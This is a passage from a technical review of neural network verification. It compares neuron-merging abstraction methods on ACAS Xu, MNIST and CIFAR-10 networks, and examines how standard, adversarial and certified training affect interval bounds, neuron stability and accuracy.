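The ordinary loop solved 784 of 900 queries in that test but only 397 in the test by Cohen and colleagues, although researchers from the same group ran both tests, and both allowed two hours and used 20 robustness properties on each network. This large difference makes the disagreement with Liu and colleagues less surprising, and is a reason to give little weight to the number of queries solved in any single test.

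In the robustness results of Elboher and colleagues, refinement appears to help either quickly or hardly at all. A tool could check the fully merged network first, allow a few refinements and then pass the query to a plain solver. On their queries, this would probably have kept most of the quick successes and avoided many of the 95 timeouts.

### Faster solvers leave less time to save

The comparisons with Marabou also depend on the solver's speed. In *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, Yuehao Liu, Yansong Dong and colleagues (2025) tested their tool ARVerifier on 186 ACAS Xu safety queries with a 30-minute limit. ARVerifier chooses which neurons to merge by comparing their weights, their ranges and their values on inputs from an adversarial attack. They combined it with Marabou and two other exact verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Verinet.

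| Solver | Alone: solved, average time | With ARVerifier: solved, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 180, 147.45 s | 183, 125.64 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 186, 7.88 s | 186, 9.52 s |
| Verinet | 186, 6.18 s | 186, 10.82 s |

Abstraction saved time only with the slowest solver. The two faster solvers each solved every query in a few seconds without abstraction, so merging and rechecking added more time than they saved. With Verinet as the solver, NARv averaged 9.76 seconds, and the method of Elboher and colleagues averaged 83.79 seconds, more than 13 times as long as Verinet alone.

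Yuehao Liu and colleagues also report network sizes of 267 neurons for ARVerifier, 274 for NARv and 986 for the older method. These are sizes after the initial abstraction, before any refinement, so they are not comparable with final sizes. But they show that NARv's smaller networks did not make it faster than a good solver working on the original network. Liu and colleagues did not run Marabou alone on the ACAS Xu queries in their retest, so the retest cannot show whether NARv saved time there either.

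### Compact networks or unneeded neurons

Ashok and colleagues doubted that networks as compact as the ACAS Xu ones would benefit from abstraction, whereas Elboher and colleagues conclude from their robustness results that networks often contain "a great deal of unneeded neurons". According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), researchers turned to neural networks to compress large tables of advice into much less memory, which favours the first view. But a compact design does not prove that every neuron is necessary. Ashok and colleagues could not easily obtain the training data, so they did not measure how many neurons they could remove without losing accuracy.

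In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) used computed bounds to look for neurons in the networks that were stable over the whole range of possible inputs. About 4.0% of neurons were always off and another 0.2% were always on, together about 13 neurons per network. They then replaced unstable neurons with linear functions wherever the error stayed within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 per neuron, this raised the total share only to 4.9%, and the computed bound on the output error reached 525.1, though they note that this bound is far from tight.

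Dividing the input space changed the result. The researchers split each of the five inputs into eight equal parts, which gave 32,768 regions, and in an average region at least 67.3% of the neurons were stable. For 50 randomly chosen regions, they also used exact verification to find neurons whose removal would never change the network's advice. In total, they could remove 82.5% of the neurons on average, and timeouts left another 7.2% undecided. They removed only 58% in one region but every neuron in some others, where the network's advice therefore followed from a linear function.

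These results support both views, depending on how much of the input space is considered. Over the whole input space, the ACAS Xu networks have little redundancy of the kinds Lahav and Katz looked for. Their method did not search for duplicate neurons or linear combinations, so the total could be higher than 4.2%. Within a small region, most neurons are unnecessary, but the proofs can take a long time. Lahav and Katz allowed up to four hours for each exact check.

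A method that uses the input region can exploit some of this local redundancy to speed up proofs. On one ACAS Xu property, Ladner and Althoff kept 61.33% of the neurons and reduced the average verification time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The reduced time includes building the smaller network, which the verifier could reuse whenever it split the input region.

The final network sizes that Elboher and colleagues report are weaker evidence of redundancy because they also depend on the query's margin. Suppose the limit in the three-neuron example is 12 instead of 7. The fully merged network never exceeds 12, so it proves the property with one neuron instead of three, a 67% reduction. This works because the higher limit tolerates a large error, even though no two of the original neurons are duplicates and none is constant. Elboher and colleagues selected points with a wide margin, so their 66%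 reduction may largely reflect the same effect.

Reducing a network to very few neurons may make its output ranges too wide to prove anything useful. Ladner and Althoff note that a competing method reduced ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons but produced output ranges with a radius of up to 10¹⁷.

These experiments cannot isolate the effect of width or depth, because all 45 networks share one architecture. The networks have different weights, since each covers a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, but the evaluations mostly pool results across networks. The experiments do show that, at the same width, the share of removable neurons can range from about 4% to 100% depending on the region.

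## Verification experiments on image classifiers

On the ACAS Xu networks, the share of removable neurons depended heavily on the input region. Those networks all have five inputs and the same architecture, whereas image classifiers can vary in size, activation function and layer types. Image classifiers also allow a comparison with the width experiments, because Ashok and colleagues tried to transfer proofs from merged MNIST networks similar to those whose accuracy they had measured.

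### Why proofs stop transferring at 19% reduction

One experiment used a 6×300 network and 200 images. DeepPoly, run directly on this network, proved robustness for 197 of the images in 48 minutes. Neurons in layers 3 to 6 were then merged, DeepPoly was run on the merged network, and the resulting bounds were widened to cover the original network.

| Neurons removed from layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Share removed | Images proved | Minutes |
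|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

A network of this size was reduced by 39.9% when accuracy was the only criterion. In the verification experiments, no proofs remain at half that reduction, and most are lost as the reduction increases from 15.3% to 18.1%.

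At 19.4%, DeepPoly still proved the merged network robust for 196 of the 200 images, but none of those proofs transferred to the original network. The transfer widens the bounds using ε, the list of distances between removed neurons and their representatives. An image's margin is the gap between the lower bound for the correct class and the highest upper bound for any other class. Because ε is the same for every image, the transfer reduces every margin by roughly the same amount. Suppose most margins are between 3 and 5. Nearly all the proofs transfer if the reduction is 2, about half if it is 4, and none if it is 6.

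The number of proofs lost also depends on which layer the neurons are removed from. Removing 10 more neurons from layer 3 lost five proofs, while increasing the number removed from layer 4 from 25 to 50 lost none. As a result, the network with 14.7% of its neurons removed kept more proofs than the one with 13.9% removed. An error in layer 3 passes through one more set of weights than an error in layer 4, and the transfer adds up absolute values each time. But removing another 50 neurons from layer 4 lost 127 proofs, presumably because the clustering had already merged the most similar neurons and had to group dissimilar ones.

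The 190 successful transfers are proofs only if ε, which Ashok and colleagues measured on sample inputs, also holds throughout each query's region. At least 187 of them are nevertheless correct, because DeepPoly proved 197 images directly and at most three of the 190 can be outside that group. However, this check repeats the computation on the original network that abstraction is meant to avoid.

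Ashok and colleagues also suggest deploying the merged network instead of the original, which avoids the transfer. The proofs then apply directly to the network in use, so merging only has to preserve accuracy and can shrink the network further. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on their original 6×1000 network but finished in less than 21 minutes on the merged version.

### NARv on MNIST and CIFAR-10

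NARv does not rely on sampled distances, so its proofs hold for the whole region. Liu and colleagues tested it on a 2×256 MNIST network, with 25 queries per radius, and on a 6×100 CIFAR-10 network, with 12 queries per radius. They allowed ten hours per query. To get hard queries, they chose radii below the one at which each network stops being robust, about 0.06 for the MNIST network and 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 network.

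The table gives the number of queries solved and the average time in seconds. Planet, like Marabou, is an exact solver.

| Network and radius | Marabou alone | Marabou with NARv | Planet alone | Planet with NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25; 60 | 25; 100 | 25; 366 | 25; 119 |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 22; 7,085 | 25; 972 | 25; 1,182 | 25; 260 |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 15; 17,063 | 25; 2,458 | 25; 1,143 | 25; 454 |
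| MNIST, 0.05 | 7; 28,465 | 20; 8,057 | 25; 1,276 | 25; 586 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12; 8,824 | 12; 1,582 | 1; 34,642 | 8; 12,682 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 4; 28,516 | 8; 12,545 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 19,097 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 15,242 | 0; 36,000 | 3; 15,250 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 0; 36,000 | 7; 15,201 | 0; 36,000 | 3; 21,187 |

Abstraction helped in 15 of the 16 comparisons. On MNIST, NARv reduced the average time most at a radius of 0.03, by 86% with Marabou and by 78% with Planet. On CIFAR-10, it raised the number of queries solved from 16 to 34 out of 48 with Marabou and from 1 to 21 with Planet.

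The exception is the easiest set of MNIST queries, which has a radius of 0.02. Marabou took a minute on average without abstraction and 65% longer with it. Planet took six minutes on the same queries, and abstraction cut that by two thirds. Whether a query is hard enough for abstraction to help therefore depends on the solver. Liu and colleagues suggest trying a fast, incomplete method first and using abstraction only on the queries it leaves unsolved.

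Changing the solver could save more time than adding abstraction. On MNIST at radii of 0.04 and 0.05, Planet alone was faster than Marabou with NARv. On CIFAR-10, Planet alone solved almost nothing, and Marabou was the better choice. The savings in the table are relative to a particular solver, as they were on the ACAS Xu networks.

The CIFAR-10 averages also combine quick successes with failures after ten hours. At a radius of 0.003, Marabou with NARv solved seven queries and failed on five, and the five failures account for 15,000 of the 15,242 seconds in the average. The successes took about seven minutes each, and those at 0.004 took about six. The counts do not separate proofs from counterexamples, so some of the quick results may be counterexamples rather than proofs on a small network.

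The counts and average times reported for Planet at 0.003 and 0.004 are inconsistent. If nine of twelve queries run for the full ten hours, the average must be at least 27,000 seconds, but the reported averages are 15,250 and 21,187. Either the counts or the times are wrong, or some runs ended early without an answer.

Liu and colleagues give the final sizes of the abstract networks only for the ACAS Xu networks. Their image experiments therefore show that sound abstraction can save a lot of time on networks with hundreds of hidden neurons, but not how many neurons it removed.

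### The input region and the activation function

Ladner and Althoff measured the reduction directly. For each network, they took 100 correctly classified test images, built a separate, sound reduced network for each image's region, and averaged the results.

The experiment used two 6×200 MNIST networks, one with ReLU and one with sigmoid activations. The tool may remove a neuron only if the neuron's range fits within a band twice as wide as the tolerance. The second number in each cell is the share of images verifiable on the original network that the tool could still verify after removing neurons.

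| Radius | Tolerance | Sigmoid: neurons kept; images verified | ReLU: neurons kept; images verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 23.9%; 69% | 55.0%; 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37.0%; 99% | 55.0%; 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 63.8%; 100% | 56.2%; 100% |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 16.4%; 94% | 36.0%; 95% |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 30.3%; 99% | 35.6%; 100% |
| 0.002 | 0.0001 | 60.0%; 100% | 34.9%; 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13.2%; 98% | 31.4%; 92% |
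| 0.001 | 0.01 | 27.8%; 100% | 28.5%; 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 58.8%; 100% | 28.8%; 100% |

For the ReLU network, the share of neurons the tool has to keep depends heavily on the radius and hardly at all on the tolerance. Most of the neurons it removes are always off in the region, so their output is exactly zero and they meet any tolerance. As the radius grows, more neurons switch on somewhere in the region, and the share the tool has to keep rises from 29% to 56%.

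The sigmoid network behaves differently because a sigmoid neuron is never exactly constant, though it is nearly constant when its weighted sum stays very high or very low. A ReLU neuron is exactly constant, but only when its sum never rises above zero. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum varies between 5.5 and 6.5. A sigmoid neuron then outputs between 0.9959 and 0.9985, which is close enough to 1 for a tolerance of 0.005 but not for 0.001. A ReLU neuron outputs between 5.5 and 6.5, so the tool has to keep it. If the sum varies between −6.5 and −5.5 instead, the sigmoid neuron outputs between 0.0015 and 0.0041, and the ReLU neuron outputs exactly 0.

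At the strictest error tolerance, the ReLU network always keeps fewer neurons than the sigmoid network. At the loosest tolerance possible without losing any image, the sigmoid network keeps 42% of its neurons at a radius of 0.005, while the ReLU network keeps 55%. The difference is about one percentage point at 0.002 and even smaller at 0.001. Saturated sigmoid neurons therefore give an advantage in this test mainly in the largest region.

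A looser tolerance can leave more neurons in the network. At a radius of 0.001, raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the share of ReLU neurons kept from 28.5% to 31.4%. Ladner and Althoff explain that aggressive merging in early layers widens the ranges in later layers, so fewer neurons there qualify for merging.

Although these reductions are sound, they remove a larger share of neurons than the accuracy-preserving ones. A 6×200 network lost 30.2% of its neurons in the width experiments, while the ReLU network here loses about 71% at the smallest radius. The networks come from different sources, but the main reason is probably that a network reduced for one small region does not have to classify any other image. For example, a neuron that detects part of a 7 may be essential to the full classifier but always off near a particular 0.

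How much time such a reduction saves depends on the verifier. Ladner and Althoff use CORA, which propagates zonotopes through the network and processes every neuron. Its running time, which averaged 0.97 seconds on the original sigmoid network, fell roughly in line with the share of neurons kept. An exact solver would gain less from the ReLU reductions, since removing neurons that are always off leaves all the unstable ones.

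### Early and late layers

The largest reductions on fully connected networks came from three ReLU networks for MNIST with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons each. With a radius and tolerance of 0.01, Ladner and Althoff kept 5% to 15% of the neurons and still verified every image. More neurons remained in the early layers and only a few in the later ones.

The same pattern appeared in the width experiments when reductions only had to preserve accuracy, but that did not guarantee it would appear in sound reductions. Computed ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, which should make later neurons harder to remove. In these networks, enough later neurons stayed off or nearly constant to outweigh that effect. Using zonotopes rather than plain intervals between layers probably also helped.

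Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights (the kernel) to every patch of an image, did not all follow this pattern. With the tolerance fixed, a ReLU version kept few neurons in its later layers, but in versions with sigmoid or tanh (another S-shaped function), the number kept rose again after the second layer. Ladner and Althoff could reduce all layers equally by adjusting the tolerance separately for each layer.

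Merging neurons in early layers also worked worse for DeepAbstract, but because errors introduced there were amplified on their way to the output. Ladner and Althoff's counts measure a different effect, the number of neurons with narrow ranges in each layer. Both effects favour merging in later layers.

### Convolutional networks and neighbouring pixels

On a convolutional network with sigmoid activations, buckets centred on 0 and 1 removed hardly any neurons. Buckets centred on the neurons' own ranges removed a large share, especially in the second layer, and the images remained verifiable. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to large areas of similar neighbouring pixels in images such as those of a truck or a horse. A kernel produces similar values throughout such an area, but these values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so buckets centred on 0 and 1 miss them.

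However, their error formula does not include similarity between neurons. Similarity matters mainly because the tool uses a movable bucket only if at least two neurons fit into it.

Convolutional neurons may have narrow ranges for the simpler reason that each one takes input from only a small patch. A neuron with a 5×5 kernel on a greyscale image has 25 incoming weights. If they average 0.1 in absolute value, a radius of 0.01 lets the neuron's sum vary by at most 2 × 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.05. The fully connected neuron in the earlier example, with 784 smaller weights, could vary by 0.47. Ladner and Althoff did not test which explanation accounts for more of the reduction.

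The reductions are large in either case. On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, about 10% of the neurons remained on average at a radius of 0.01. Although the networks differ in size, the tool kept roughly the same number of neurons in the fourth layer of each. Ashok and colleagues similarly found that later layers shrink to about 30 neurons whatever their original width, but here the reduction is sound. A much larger CIFAR-10 network, with up to 32,768 neurons in a layer, also shrank. It kept more neurons at a radius of 0.01 than at 0.001, though the difference became smaller in later layers.

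The same method can compress the image. Ladner and Althoff put a small network that copies its input in front of the classifier, then reduce the copy. For a CIFAR-10 image of a truck, with a radius of 0.01, all 3,072 input values fit into 21 buckets. On an MNIST network with sigmoid activations, an average of 28 of the 784 input neurons remained, and the total time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. The compression loses precision about pixels that affect several neurons, because the compressed network treats those effects as independent.

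### Cutting connections instead of merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, uses the small patches in another way. Their tool, CNN-Abs, cuts all the connections into a late convolutional or pooling layer and treats that layer's neurons as inputs that can take any value within their computed bounds. The neurons before that layer no longer affect the output, so the tool deletes them. If the proof fails, the tool restores some connections, along with the earlier neurons that feed them.

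This works only because the network is convolutional. Restoring one neuron in a convolutional network brings back a cone of earlier neurons that widens towards the image. In a fully connected network, it brings back every neuron in all the earlier layers, so a partly refined network is hardly smaller than the original. Ostrovsky and colleagues therefore expect the method to remove a negligible number of neurons from fully connected networks.

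The CNN-Abs experiments used three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, 100 images, and perturbation radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. With a one-hour limit, CNN-Abs solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone. On the queries that both solved, CNN-Abs took 84.3% as long as Marabou on average. This gain is modest compared with NARv's, though the networks are larger and the method is cruder.

The final network sizes fell into two groups. When the property held, the loop usually ended on a small network after few refinements. The tool often had to restore the whole network to find a genuine counterexample, because a counterexample on the abstract network includes values for the freed neurons, and usually no real image produces exactly those values. Final abstract size can therefore depend on the answer to the query as well as on the network's redundancy. The property held in 526 of the 575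 queries that at least one of the two tools solved, so the average gain mostly reflects queries where the property was proved.

Ostrovsky and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which neurons to restore during refinement, plus a random choice, and found that all performed similarly. They conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective. This fits NARv's CIFAR-10 results, in which runs either succeeded quickly or timed out.

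### Letting more pixels vary

A region can also grow because more pixels are free to change, even if no pixel's permitted range widens. *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, by Bassan and colleagues, provides evidence on this kind of growth. They look for a small set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantees the predicted class under any permitted change to the others. The search begins with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each attempt is a verification query, and each success enlarges the region for the next query.

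One method uses the sound reduction of Ladner and Althoff. It starts with a very small network and adds neurons back only when a proof fails. This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Most decisions about pixels came from the coarser networks.

They also ran the search at fixed network sizes, with a limit of 100 seconds for MNIST and 1,000 seconds for CIFAR-10. The table shows the average number of pixels still fixed when the search ended (lower is better).

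| Share of neurons kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 507 | 851 |
| 20% | 421 | 806 |
| 30% | 340 | 687 |
| 50% | 286 | 346 |
| 70% | 326 | 312 |
| 90% | 373 | 311 |
| 100% (original network) | 409 | 449 |
| Increased as needed | 204 | 308 |

The verifier checks each pixel quickly on very small abstract networks but often fails to prove that the pixel can vary. It can prove more on large networks but runs out of time. The best fixed size was about half the original network for MNIST and 70% to 90% of it for CIFAR-10. Shrinking the network to 10% of its original size gave a worse result than no abstraction, so reducing it as much as possible is not a good goal in itself.

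Increasing the abstract network's size as needed worked much better than any fixed size on MNIST. The first queries have few free pixels and need few neurons, and both numbers grow in later queries. On CIFAR-10, this approach had almost no advantage over keeping 70% or 90% of the neurons throughout. Results varied widely between images on both datasets, so small differences in the table mean little.

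### Checkable proofs and unproved reductions

All these reductions depend on software, and a bug in the merging step could invalidate a proof. In 2025 work on proof production, Elboher and colleagues set out rules that let an independent program check both that the abstract network satisfies the property and that it over-approximates the original network. The rules cover Ladner and Althoff's reduction, with Marabou as the solver. The work presents a design for sound reductions but no measurements yet.

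Elboher and colleagues expect abstraction to also make proofs shorter. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of times it splits a neuron into its on and off cases. Abstraction should therefore shorten proofs most when it removes unstable neurons, and removing ReLU neurons that are always off may shorten them much less.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer et al., 2026) targets unstable neurons directly, but its reduction is not sound. Its networks model chemical processes inside larger optimisation problems and do not classify images. If a neuron is off for at least 90% of sampled inputs, the method may lower its bias until it is off for all of them, then delete it. The method treats neurons that are nearly always on in a similar way and merges neurons whose sampled values are almost proportional. It then adjusts the next layer's biases to compensate for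 the average error.

Plate and colleagues made nearly stable neurons stable, which reduced computing time by 40% to 50% on a problem that combined three such networks to plan the production of aviation fuel. The solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. A small error is acceptable in planning, but a verification tool would have to bound the error over the whole region. The method gives no such bound because it judges neurons only on samples.

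### Ranking the factors

Region size has the clearest effect because researchers can vary it without changing the network. On the 6×200 ReLU network, a fivefold increase in radius nearly doubled the share of neurons that Ladner and Althoff had to keep. The share rose less on the sigmoid network, from 28% to 37% at a tolerance of 0.01. In the searches by Bassan and colleagues, freeing more pixels also required more neurons.

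Both DeepAbstract's transfers and Ladner and Althoff's counts suggest that reduction works better in later layers. Differences in training can't explain this, because the comparisons are between layers of the same network. The sigmoid and tanh convolutional networks are exceptions, at least when the tolerance is fixed.

The evidence on activation functions is weaker. It comes mainly from one ReLU network and one sigmoid network, and the difference between them almost vanished at small radii when every image had to remain verifiable. Architecture ranks last of the four, although convolutional networks produced some of the largest reductions. None of these experiments compares a convolutional network with a fully connected one of similar size and accuracy on the same task.

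These experiments do not separate the effects of width, depth, weight signs and duplicated neurons. The three CIFAR-10 networks that kept similar numbers of neurons in one layer suggest that extra width can be soundly removed, but only for that layer and radius. NARv's two image networks differ in width, depth and dataset.

Another comparison suggests that training may matter more than any of the four factors in this ranking. At a radius of 0.005 and a tolerance of 0.01, Ladner and Althoff kept 55% of the neurons in the 6×200 ReLU network. At twice that radius and the same tolerance, they kept at most 15% in the 6×256 ReLU network. Both networks classify MNIST digits, have the same depth and are almost equally wide, and the larger radius should have made the second one harder to reduce. The difference must therefore come largely from their weights, and so probably from how they were trained.

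## Comparisons of standard, adversarial and certified training

Training determines how widely each neuron's value ranges over an input region, how many neurons are stable, and the size and signs of the weights. Merging depends on all of these. Researchers have compared them across training methods, but usually to study verification in general rather than merging.

Standard training minimises the loss on the unaltered training images. Adversarial training first alters each image to raise the loss. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss while staying within the permitted region. It may miss the worst image in the region, so the loss it finds is at most the true worst case. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually computed with interval bound propagation (IBP).

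### The certified training loss

Suppose the values entering a layer have centres c and can move by at most r in either direction. With weights W and biases b, the layer's weighted sums have centres Wc + b and can move by at most |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns a range from l to h into a range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(h). Repeating these steps through the network gives, for each wrong class i, an upper bound uᵢ on how far its score can exceed that of the correct class t.

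The usual classification loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − y_t)), summed over the wrong classes. It rises with every difference yᵢ − y_t, so for every input in the region

loss ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ)).

Certified training with IBP minimises the right-hand side. With two classes, if the difference has its centre at −3 and can move by 2, the bound is −1. The certified loss is then 0.31, compared with 0.05 on the unaltered image. Training can lower the certified loss by moving the centre further down or by narrowing the range. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) describes the centre as an accuracy term and the range as a robustness term, which generally conflict.

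Smaller weights can narrow a network's ranges, as can neurons that stay off throughout the region, since their ranges have zero width. The ranges can also be narrower if the network computes the same function with less cancellation between positive and negative weights.

### When interval bounds are exact

A network without ReLUs might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons with values 2x and x. If the output is their sum, 3x, it ranges from −3 to 3, and IBP computes this range exactly. If the output is their difference, x, it ranges from −1 to 1, but IBP still gives −3 to 3 because it treats the two neurons as independent.

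The difference comes from the path products, the products of the weights along each path from input to output. They are 2 and 1 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. More generally, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that, for two linear layers, interval bounds are exact for every input region if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have products of opposite signs.

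This condition is stricter than the one for merging without copies. If all paths from an input to a single output agree in sign, then so do all paths to the output from any hidden neuron that the input reaches, because the same path from the input can precede each of them. No such neuron needs a second copy. The converse fails for y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where both neurons are inc and neither needs a copy, but the path products are 1 and −1.

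Having several outputs makes the condition harder to meet. A two-layer linear network with only non-zero weights cannot compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with exact interval bounds. If a network has 10 inputs and 10 outputs, and neither its weights nor its overall input-output matrix contain zeros, the condition allows only 19 of that matrix's 100 signs to be chosen freely. Zero weights can avoid this restriction. If one hidden neuron carries only x₁ and another only x₂, each input reaches each output by a single non-zero path, so no paths can cancel.

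### How training changes the bounds

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the radius of the best possible interval divided by the radius that IBP computes. It is 1 when IBP is exact and 1/3 for the difference of 2x and x. In a two-layer linear network with random starting weights, tightness shrinks like 1/√n as the hidden width n grows. At a width of 500 it is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times as wide as they need to be. Both this √n and the one in the worst-case merging error arise because absolute values add up where signed terms would mostly cancel. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth.

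Training can reverse most of this loss. The table shows results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 2/255 is about 0.008. SABR, a method by Müller and colleagues, applies interval bounds only to a small box around an adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust.

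| Training | Radius | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

After IBP training at the larger radius, the intervals are about 2% wider than the best possible ones. After PGD training, they are over 100 times as wide as the best possible ones. The table has no row for standard training, but in another experiment Mao and colleagues varied the training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05 and found that tightness hardly changed with PGD training. PGD at the smallest radius is practically standard training, so adversarial training seems to do little for interval bounds.

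These figures are for very small regions around each image, in which no neuron switches on or off, but they are a good approximation for somewhat larger regions. On a small MNIST network, the average error was below 0.5% up to a radius of 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

Weight size also affects the width of the intervals themselves. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculate that a layer with n inputs and random starting weights multiplies the average interval width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. Under Xavier (Glorot) initialisation, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. They propose starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1. This standard deviation follows the same 1/n scaling under which the worst-case merging error would stop growing as the network gets wider.

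But training can move the weights away from that starting point. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers in their networks widened intervals by a factor of 10 to 100 before the ReLUs narrowed them again.

### Stable and dead neurons

Müller and colleagues also counted stable neurons in seven-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, using interval bounds at a radius of 2/255.

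| Training | On for the unaltered image | Always on | Always off | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

On the unaltered images, the SABR and PGD networks have almost the same share of active neurons, but they differ in how many neurons the bounds can show to be stable across the region. The PGD network has 55 times as many neurons that the bounds cannot show to be stable as the IBP network.

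Much of that gap probably comes from loose bounds. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, estimated instability by feeding each network 50 random perturbations of an image and counting the neurons that switched. Every neuron counted this way is unstable, though the sample can miss others. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many switching neurons as a network trained with EDAC, a stronger adversarial method than PGD. Both had far fewer than the network with standard training.

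The factors of 3 on MNIST and 55 on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable, but they suggest that many neurons in adversarially trained networks are stable even though intervals cannot prove it. A merging tool with more precise bounds, such as the zonotopes of Ladner and Althoff, might therefore remove many more neurons from these networks than the IBP results suggest.

For certified networks, sampling and interval bounds give nearly the same share of unstable neurons. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they bound it between 0.97% and 1.26% after IBP training, and between 1.53% and 3.42% after MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses.

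Most stable neurons are always off, and IBP training favours this because an always-off neuron adds nothing to the bounds. In a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that Shi and colleagues trained for a radius of 8/255, 90.6% of neurons were always off. Adding batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's sums to a standard mean and spread, reduced this to 75.9% and raised the always-on share from 7.4% to 21.3%.

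The network with more active neurons had a lower error on ordinary images (51.7% versus 57.4%) and a smaller share of images without a robustness proof (65.6% versus 69.9%). Dead neurons make verification easier, but too many of them waste capacity. It is not obvious how many a network should have, since in *CTBENCH* the MTL-IBP network for MNIST at perturbation radius 0.1 had fewer active neurons than the IBP network and was more accurate.

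### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*CTBENCH* provides the fairest comparison of accuracy, because it uses the same seven-layer architecture throughout and tunes every method's settings. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images, with certified accuracy in brackets. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, with 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Standard | PGD | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
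| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 98.87% (98.26%) | 99.18% (98.37%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.54% (93.80%) | 98.74% (93.90%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 67.49% (55.99%) | 78.82% (64.41%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 48.51% (35.28%) | 54.28% (35.41%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 26.77% (19.82%) | 35.97% (27.73%) |

Certified training lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 even the better of the two certified methods lowers it by 12 points at the small radius and 37 at the large one. Most merging experiments use MNIST, so relying on them could easily lead readers to underestimate this loss.

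The PGD networks have a certified accuracy of roughly zero, but this estimate comes from only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. The true certified accuracy could be as high as a quarter. An uncertified network can also be robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD network withstood a strong attack on 72.4% of test images, compared with 67.7% for MTL-IBP under a different attack of similar strength.

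### Whether certified networks are simpler

*CTBENCH* used three verifiers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to test whether certified networks are easy to verify only because they are simple. If so, the verifier that needs the least compute should handle all of them. That verifier uses only intervals. CROWN-IBP adds linear bounds, and MN-BAB also splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases.

| Training | Proved by IBP | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by MN-BAB |
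|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The IBP-trained network is simple in this sense, since intervals alone verify nearly every image that the strongest verifier can. The MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy of the three, but intervals alone verify almost no images for it. Verifying it requires case splitting, which is feasible because so few of its neurons are unstable. At this radius, MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of only 0.01, so a small amount of interval training can be enough to make a network verifiable without making its interval bounds tight.

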